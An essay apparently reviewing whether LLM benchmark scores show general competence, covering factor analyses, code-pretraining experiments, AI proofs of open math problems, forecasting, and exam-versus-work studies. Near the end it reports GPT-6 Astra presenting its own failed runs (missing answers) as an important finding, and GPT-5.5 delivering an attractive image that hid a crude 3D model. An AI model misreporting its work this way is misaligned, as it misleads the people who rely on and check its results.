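Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, nine of them drawn from MMLU. They started with 3,862 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and removed those that were too similar to others. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% for people.

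This doesn't necessarily mean that ability is more general in models. Ilić and Gignac point out that models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, so luck affects their scores less. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and adding one that did would probably have weakened the factor. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Each set had about 50 questions or fewer, and models averaged around 32% on both, where guessing would give 25%. With so few questions and scores so near chance, luck probably made the correlation look much weaker than it is.

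Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families (groups of related models of different sizes). They used *principal components*, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. The second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Using components like these, they accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from the results of weaker models.

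*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the most recent large study, uses a leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. It covers 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings twice. Eight benchmarks measure skills such as scientific knowledge and instruction following. The other four are "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work or tasks for agents, though whether their scores predict real work is a separate question. The main analysis uses the 96 configurations that had all 12 scores. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the *common variance*, which excludes variance specific to one test.

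Zhu then asked how much of this was due to newer models being better at everything. In the invented table, chemistry and coding scores both rise by an average of eight points a year. Subtracting this trend from both lowers their correlation from 0.7 to 0.17. When Zhu adjusted the real scores the same way, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6%.

That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With only one configuration per model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the factor is spurious.

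### Why two tests of the same data disagree

Zhu also tested whether the economic benchmarks measure something that a general score misses, and got opposite answers from two methods.

The structural method tests whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. A component's *eigenvalue* is the amount of variance it captures, measured in units of one test's variance, so the eigenvalues for 12 tests add up to 12. The first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53 and the second 0.91, while the second can reach 1.57 by chance in random data of the same size. Zhu decided in advance to count only components that exceed the chance level, and by this rule the data contain only one factor. There was still only one after the adjustment for release date, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

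For the predictive method, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted the scores on it from the other 11. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be chance. (The first factor alone explained only 11%, so it was a poor substitute for the plain average.)

The methods give different results because the first counts an extra dimension only if it is large, while the second counts it if it helps predict scores. Suppose two students have the same average grade but one is better with numbers. Knowing this helps a teacher predict their physics grades, even if such differences are too small across the whole school to count as a second factor. A sample of 96 also makes it hard for the structural method to detect a second factor, since chance alone can produce a fairly large second component.

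I wouldn't conclude from this that economic benchmarks measure a separate skill. Three factors also improved the predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to paid work. The improvement appeared with linear regression, but three factors did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Zhu also never hid all four economic benchmarks at once, which would be a stricter test.

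Other researchers disagree about the number of factors, partly because they use different rules for counting them. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one factor, plus correlations it didn't explain between tests with similar content, such as MMLU and the GSM8K word problems.

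### Has the factor weakened?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor was strongest around 2023 and has since declined. It divides models into periods and measures the share of variance that the first component captures in each period.

| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
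| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | Not reported |

Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories all first built larger versions of much the same model, and later began to specialize, for example in long chains of reasoning. Specializing would make one model better at competition mathematics and another at routine coding.

The samples are too small to establish this. The study never confirms a second factor statistically, and its check can't be applied to the last four models. Leading models were also close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks by then. When all the scores are between 90% and 95%, a few ambiguous questions can change the ranking, which lowers correlations even if the models haven't specialized. Zhu's newer data, which include harder tests, still have one dominant factor.

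### What does a general factor prove?

A general factor summarizes the correlations between tests without identifying their cause. At least five things could produce one:

1. The models share a single ability, and some have more of it than others.
2. They learn from much the same web text, so a model that absorbs more of it improves in every subject the web covers.
3. Some models are larger, and larger models do better at almost everything.
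4. Some are newer, and developers have since improved their data and methods.
5. Laboratories all work on the same tests and improve their scores on each one separately.

The first explanation is the general-competence view. The second and fifth fit the deflationary argument. Size and release date are consistent with either view, because they don't explain how a model improves. A larger model might reason better, or it might just store more facts about every subject.

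There is good evidence that size matters. Ilić and Gignac found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the general factor and the number of weights. Ruan and colleagues found a close relationship within each family of models:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

S is the model's score on the first component, C is the computation used in training, and θ and ν are constants for the family. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore adds about the same amount to S. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors extracted from models' scores are often proxies for model size. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores on one set of tests, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

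Scores also rise together partly because of release date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks correlate more strongly when the models compared span a long period. But release date doesn't seem to explain all of the correlation. In Krakauer's data, removing the trend over time reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77% across 19 models, and every correlation remained positive.

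The effect of shared web text is harder to isolate. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) tested models on eight tasks in Danish, including questions from the Danish citizenship test. One component captured 75% of the variance in scores, but the overall ranking correlated only about 0.5 with English leaderboards. This could mean that the amount of Danish in the training text matters as well as general ability. But the comparison covers 15 models at most, so the true correlation could be much higher or close to zero.

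Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies all the tasks, and developers can only improve that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores.

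Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its own data. Models that score high on this component are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which fits the company's focus on coding agents. The component was only borderline significant.

### Why more correlations won't settle it

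The five causes tend to occur together. A newer model is usually larger, was trained on more text, and comes from a laboratory that has had more time to prepare its models for the standard tests, including by training them on the test formats. If well-funded laboratories hired lawyers, chemists and programmers to write training data, that could produce the scores in the invented table without any ability common to the three subjects. A single improvement in reasoning could produce the same scores, and the factor model would then have the same loadings.

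Adding more tests doesn't help much to separate the possible causes if they all affect the new tests too. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so similar content adds little to the correlation. We would expect this if models had a general competence, but also if newer or better-funded models scored higher in every category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, and interpreted this partly as a sign that current benchmarks mostly measure the same thing.

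Statistical adjustment works best when the causes vary separately, as they would if some old models were large and some new ones small. When the causes move together, the result can depend heavily on which models are in the sample and what the researcher adjusts for. Among 58 configurations whose training computation was known, Zhu found that adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3 points.

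Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether it follows the general factor. But outsiders can't see a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it. The esoteric programming languages come fairly close to such a test, and SWE-bench Verified scores predicted poorly how well agents did in them. That comparison covered only six agents, though, which is too few to say whether the same would be true across models of very different sizes and ages.

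### A factor in people isn't the same evidence

A person who does well on a vocabulary test will probably do better than average on a reasoning test too. That prediction works whatever causes the correlation, and psychologists still disagree about the cause. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence* explains that the meaning of *g*, the general factor in test scores, is still up for debate.

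Krakauer describes several theories that accept the correlations but don't explain them by a single underlying capacity. In the *sampling theory*, each test draws on many small mental processes, and scores correlate because different tests use some of the same ones. A law exam might require reading, memory and the ability to rule out bad options, while a chemistry exam might require reading, memory and arithmetic. In *mutualism*, abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier.

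The sampling theory would also suit language models. It is close to the general-competence view's claim that different subjects share many procedures, and it doesn't require one central faculty of reasoning. But it doesn't establish how widely those procedures apply, since two exams could have many in common and still share almost none with a task that isn't text-based.

The two populations also differ. Developers choose training data with benchmarks in mind, whereas nobody designs people to do well on a list of tests. Many models are finetuned versions of others, so they aren't separate individuals as human test-takers are. Kearns adds that human populations have nothing like the laws that connect a model's size to its scores. A group of models released over several years is more like a group of children aged 6 to 16. Vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly in such a group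 because older children are better at both, but that wouldn't show that running depends on vocabulary.

### Changing the training text

An experiment can separate causes that always occur together in existing models. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) trained models on different amounts of computer code. The models all had the same design, 374 million weights and the same developers, so differences in size, age or laboratory couldn't explain the results.

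The team ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, they trained each model on 132 billion tokens in total, with code replacing up to 90% of the English text. In the second, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of English, then added up to 132 billion tokens of code for some models and extra English for others. For each mixture, they trained five models from different random starting points.

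| Task | Example | Effect of more code |
|---|---|---|
| Turning sentences into logical notation | Marking who ate what in "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" | Better |
| Arithmetic | 68824 times 42716, with several options | Better |
| Changing active sentences to passive | "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" | Worse |
| Working out implied answers | Whether "sharks never attack anybody" means yes or no to "aren't you afraid?" | Worse |
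| Finding the shared meaning of word parts | What "pyre" and "pyrotechnics" have in common | Worse |
| General knowledge | How many legs horses have | Worse |

As code replaced English, arithmetic scores peaked at 40–50% code and then tended to fall. For logical notation, the team finetuned the models on the task, then tested them on new combinations of familiar words and structures. On the harder combinations in the simpler of two notations, the trend amounted to a gain of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code.

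Models that had read more code were better at working out which word played which role in a sentence, but generally no better at matching brackets. This counts against the explanation that code helps only because it looks like logical notation, which also has brackets that have to match. Something useful had carried over from programs to sentences, as the general-competence view predicts.

Yet code lowered scores on passive sentences and general knowledge. If it had improved one ability behind all the tests, those scores should have risen too. They fell even when the models had read just as much English, so the loss wasn't simply due to missing text. Petty and colleagues suspect that a higher share of code weakens tendencies that help models with natural language. Across the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a large benchmark, more code made the effects more varied and raised scores most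 on the tasks that benefited anyway. When code replaced English, the average change on multiple-choice tasks was too small to rule out chance.

This is the best evidence here against a single shared ability, but it comes from very small models. A larger model may have enough capacity to learn from code without getting worse at anything else. Petty and colleagues cite a study that reached similar conclusions with models of about 2.8 billion weights, but these are still far smaller than the leading models. They also didn't test how post-training affects the results.

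If the same trade-offs exist in larger models, a developer who wants better arithmetic and better general knowledge has to supply training data for both. Developers with enough money can do that for every subject on the standard leaderboards, and the scores will rise together. A skill that no leaderboard measures and nobody collects data for would improve only as far as training on the other subjects carries over to it.

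## Can models answer questions whose answers nobody had?

Every test discussed so far has an answer key. Even a new olympiad problem comes with its setter's solution, which is why Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) separates such puzzles from open questions. Nobody can write a key for an unsolved math problem or a question about a future event, so a model that answers one correctly can't have read the answer.

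If the deflationary argument is right, successes on such questions will be rare and will stay close to published methods. Successes in mathematics stopped being rare in the autumn of 2026, but it is harder to say how close they stay to published methods.

### A proof about prime numbers

Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far off that estimate can be. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 10^12. In October 2026, a model from OpenAI proved a much weaker limit, roughly 10^21 for numbers of this size. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

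Alpöge directed the work closely. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof builds on Stepanov's proof of a similar theorem about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses functions that vanish many times over at the same point, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed getting the same effect from a long chain of theta lifts, a known construction. For numbers up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, or about a thousand for numbers up to a million.

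Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean without an accompanying paper. Lean is a language in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the day after its release.

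This is weak evidence of what a model can do alone, because Alpöge, an expert who had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, chose the approach. But Claude did far more than look things up for him, since he says he has little mastery of some of the theory that the later stages depend on.

### An algorithm that experts thought impossible

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of *n* whole numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. A clever method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. Most computer scientists believed that no method could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier that calls both conjectures widely believed, partly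 because many people had tried and failed to find faster methods.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both conjectures with a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method would need a list of about 10^376 numbers to take half as many steps as the old one, so the result has no practical use yet. It matters because computer scientists had spent years showing that a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for many others. They had taken these connections as evidence that all the problems were hard, but the connections now give slightly faster methods for all of them.

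The two authors knew the field well enough to check the proof themselves. They also rewrote it, added citations the model had left out, and strengthened the result. Soon afterwards, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different proof of the 3SUM result that takes about five pages.

A model that repeated the consensus in its training text would have answered that no faster method exists. McCoy and colleagues found that models tend to favor probable text, and the probable answer here was false. A prompt that asks for a faster algorithm would weaken that tendency, but the model would still have to find the algorithm.

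Still, Chan and colleagues describe the model's key step as a modification of matrix multiplication techniques from 1981 and 1982. Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with a student, using other algebraic constructions, without success. She later concluded that the internal model had been unnecessary, because a released Claude model needed only two simple prompts when given the student's notes, the 1982 paper and a paper stating a related conjecture.

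That experiment shows how close the experts had come, but it probably understates what the first model did. When Vassilevska Williams ran it, she already knew which approach to suggest and knew to attach the 1982 paper, which had been available to everyone in the field for more than forty years.

### Four thousand problems and little guidance

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. The papers cover 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had tried, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

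OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, but other accounts also suggest that models need little direction. Dave Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, describes the usual procedure in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026). The user gives the model a link to an open problem, perhaps adds some encouragement, and waits an hour or two. So models don't always need a human expert to pick the route, as Alpöge did.

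Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break the release down:

| | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Of these, fully solved | 63% |
| Of these, solved in special cases | 27% |
| Of these, with a complete computer-checked proof | 42% |
| Of these, settled by a counterexample | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn in the first days | 3 |

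The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. That would be a very low score on an exam, but specialists had failed to solve these problems, and OpenAI's model mostly had one attempt at each.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, to compare this wave of results with the past. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that counting solved problems from a list is a crude way to measure progress, and people found some of these solutions with heavy assistance from AI, but neither point comes close to explaining a jump of that size.

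Counterexamples are the easiest AI successes to explain without reasoning, because a computer can sometimes refute a claim about all numbers by trying candidates until one fails, with no understanding of why. djbinder found that they made up only about a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release is also about a fifth.

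### How new are the ideas?

A problem can be unsolved even though every technique needed to solve it has been published. The more careful version of the deflationary argument therefore depends on whether models invent techniques or recombine existing ones.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes an example of recombination from his own field. A favorite trick of his replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that develop it, to solve two problems that Sauer thinks could hardly be further apart. He still calls the solutions "deeply creative."

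OpenAI's October result on the primes is a similar case. Leech and colleagues quote a commentator who says "nothing much" in it is original, and the paper presenting the result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet Frank Calegari, a number theorist, writes that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Other proofs depart further from earlier work. One concerns whether some procedure can always decide if an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for whole numbers. To extend that result to fractions, they looked for a formula of a certain kind that would pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody found one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof does not use such a formula.

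The best candidate for a new idea may be the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for much of her career, read the paper the night it was released. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she writes that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of two codes known to specialists. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI to follow it. Her first impression is uncertain, since the code may have seemed strange partly because the paper explains it poorly. A computer has checked that the proof is valid, but this doesn't show where the idea came from.

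James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, made a similar judgment about an earlier result by Claude on the function that the Riemann hypothesis is about. He told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

### The case for recombination

A defender of the deflationary argument can accept all these results. Mathematics may be better recorded in writing than any other subject. Its notation is standardized, its papers give the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and many are free to read. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, complains that models learned to reason by copying what mathematicians had published. Models are also trained on papers from every branch of mathematics, whereas a specialist in one branch may never see a useful method from another. On this account, centuries of work left thousands of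 problems that anyone who knew all the existing methods could solve, and models are now solving them.

Many of the results may well recombine known methods, but finding the right combination is hard. If a branch of mathematics has a thousand standard techniques and a proof uses five of them in a particular order, there are 10^15 possible sequences. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's model used between 1 and 20 million tokens per result, so it can't have tried more than a tiny fraction of them. It must have been good at picking out the promising ones. It presumably learned to do this from published proofs, as doctoral students do. Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If recombining known methods doesn't count as general competence, most human mathematicians lack it too.

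Mathematicians can check a proof, and Lean can do it automatically, so a developer can let a model fail on nine problems out of ten and publish only the solution to the tenth. Developers can also use these checks in training, by rewarding a model for proofs that pass. A client can't filter a lawyer's advice this way, because nobody can tell on the day it's given which parts are good. The results show that models can find new answers where errors are easy to detect, but not how often models are right when nobody can check.

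### Events that haven't happened yet

Forecasting lacks that safeguard because no program can verify a forecast before the event. People and models can also answer the same forecasting questions at the same time.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) notes that no AI had won it before.

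Forecasting bots can't have read the outcomes, but they may have read nearly everything else they need. Forecasting questions tend to take familiar forms, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by a certain date. A model can look up how often similar bills have passed, then adjust that rate based on the latest news. If a betting market covers the same event, the model can read the odds too. A tie with professionals is therefore good evidence that models can weigh known kinds of information about a new case. It is weaker evidence that they can forecast events with no precedent, where past frequencies can't help anyone.

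The speed of the change is a bigger problem for the deflationary argument. The web was already full of news, statistics and advice on forecasting when the bots trailed by 20 points. The bots may have needed similar text to catch up, but their improvement over the year came from using it better.

### Which kinds of similarity are left?

An identical or reworded item, the top two rungs of the ladder of similarity, can't explain how a model proves an open conjecture unless somebody had already proved it in an obscure paper. Problems solved this way sometimes stay on lists of open questions. That could account for a few of OpenAI's 372 results, but number theorists would not have overlooked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

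The middle rung, the same type of question, applies only weakly to open problems. An open conjecture resembles a solved one in that both call for a proof, but in that sense open problems are also in distribution for any well-trained mathematician. The specialists who failed on these problems had studied the same kind of proofs, so the resemblance doesn't make the problems easy.

Every one of these problems belongs to a field with a large literature, so it is unclear what a model could do in a branch of mathematics that had none. People also chose the problems. Nicholas Williams points out in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians first have to work out what the good conjectures are, and a count of solved problems can't measure this ability.

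## Do exam scores predict performance at work?

Proving theorems is part of a mathematician's job, but most paid work looks much less like an exam. Employers rely on exams anyway, because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Someone who reasons well about contracts on an exam will probably also learn a new filing system faster than average, so employers can use a few hours of testing to estimate skills that would take months to observe.

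Psychologists measure how well test scores predict job performance by correlating applicants' scores with later ratings of their work. For tests of general cognitive ability, they long put the correlation at about 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered it to 0.31 and concluded that such tests are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. If you pick two workers at random, the one with the higher test score is also the better worker about 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.51, and 60% of the time at 0.31.

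The two figures differ because of a statistical correction. An employer can only rate the people it hired. If it hired mostly high scorers, their scores differ little, and the correlation between scores and ratings is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward, and Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews adjusted it too much. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the corrections and rejects the lower estimate. The new estimates also changed the ranking of hiring methods, and structured interviews may now be the strongest predictor, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the field's professional society.

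Both figures describe differences among people, and nearly all people can do the basics that exams don't test, such as noticing that a page is missing. A model may lack some of these basics and still outscore most candidates, so its exam score can be a much worse guide to its performance at work than a correlation of 0.31 suggests.

### Which candidates did GPT-4 beat on the bar exam?

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam was perhaps the most widely repeated exam result of 2023. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, tried to find out where the percentile came from. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. The figure most likely came from a chart for a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, so the chart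 would compare GPT-4 mainly with repeat takers.

Martínez kept GPT-4's score of 298 and changed the comparison group. The table shows the resulting percentiles.

| Compared with | Overall | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| All July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| July candidates on their first attempt | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

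The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. To see how they are related, suppose 30 of every 100 first-time candidates fail. If GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, it outscores all 30 who failed and 32 of the 70 who passed, which is about 46% of new lawyers.

GPT-4 got 158 points on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam and 140 on the written half, while the average first-time candidate gets about 144 on each. Martínez doesn't establish why the essays were weaker. GPT-4 also did no better than GPT-3.5 on three other exams that involve writing, including AP English Literature, which suggests the problem was essays in general rather than law. In an essay, the candidate has to work out which legal issues the facts raise, without a list of options that includes the right answer.

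The essay score is doubtful. The graders were lawyers with no training as bar examiners, and they reported using no official rubric. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from people who had passed the bar exam in Maryland, and at first they knew which essays GPT-4 had written. Martínez suspects they were too generous. If the essays had scored nine points lower, they would have fallen below the 5th percentile of those who passed.

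Even the multiple-choice result depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when it was simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions, worked answers and a prescribed format. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

GPT-4 is now obsolete. Most of its improvement over GPT-3.5 remains after the correction. Among first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. But GPT-4 did worst on the part of the exam most like a lawyer's daily work, where it scored below about 85% of newly qualified lawyers.

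### Patients who leave things out

An exam question includes all the relevant facts, but a patient may leave some out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomized experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, named conditions that could explain the symptoms, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked.

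When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Some participants gave the model only part of the description, and some didn't adopt a correct suggestion. Neither medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

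The models could apply their medical knowledge to new case descriptions, so the result doesn't show that they had only memorized exam answers. They failed to get the relevant facts from worried people who didn't know which ones mattered. Written medical exams supply those facts, and doctors learn to draw them out mostly by working with patients. The experiment used models from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions.

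### Freelance projects

The bar exam and the medical experiment each concern a single profession. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on a wide range of jobs that clients had paid for. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work. After removing unsuitable ones and adding some from other sources, they had 240 projects, including architectural plans, product designs, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

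An agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed about 94% of the time. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The team keeps 230 of the projects private, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain a high score.

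In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Some failures were crude. Agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, drew a house whose appearance changed between views, or handed over corrupt files. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing, data collection and code for charts. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that agents often failed because they couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a 3D model or playing a game.

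| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November result comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

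Better models explain only part of the rise, because the agents in the July results also had much more help than the earlier ones. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized its work the way a demanding client would. Still, a human professional also has software and time to revise, so the newer setup is the fairer comparison.

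The July results also show that a deliverable can easily look better than it is. One client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI, it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges.

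### Office work

OpenAI built its own test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), at about the same time, and its results were much higher. The test covers 44 well-paid occupations that people do mostly on computers, drawn from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

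Other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks used for the main results, they rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

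In October 2025, the best model matched professionals on almost half of the paid tasks in GDPval, and the best agent matched them on a fortieth of those in the Remote Labor Index. The length of the work probably isn't the reason, because agents did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that take people longer. GDPval's tasks are closer to exam questions than the Index's are, because each prompt contains all the information the task requires. Patwardhan et al. also left out work that depends on talking to colleagues, on proprietary software or on extensive *tacit knowledge*, which people have but rarely write down. When they removed some context from the prompts, the models did worse.

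This difference is good evidence for the deflationary argument. Both sets consist of work somebody would pay for, and models did far better on the set with more writing and spreadsheets and less animation and 3D design. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found broad, steady improvement by models across more than 6,000 job tasks, based on over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. That fits the general-competence view, but the study covered only text-based tasks, so it can't show whether models are improving at the same pace on other work.

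### Why 65% is a pass in an exam and a failure at work

Epoch AI tested models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. None of the work was good enough to use without changes.

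One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of their answers too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee who made that mistake might have nothing to publish, even if they got most of the experiment right.

A model can make many mistakes on an exam and still do well, because the score adds up the right answers. GPT-4 got about a quarter of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions wrong but beat 79% of first-time candidates on that half of the exam. At work, one serious mistake can make a client reject a whole project.

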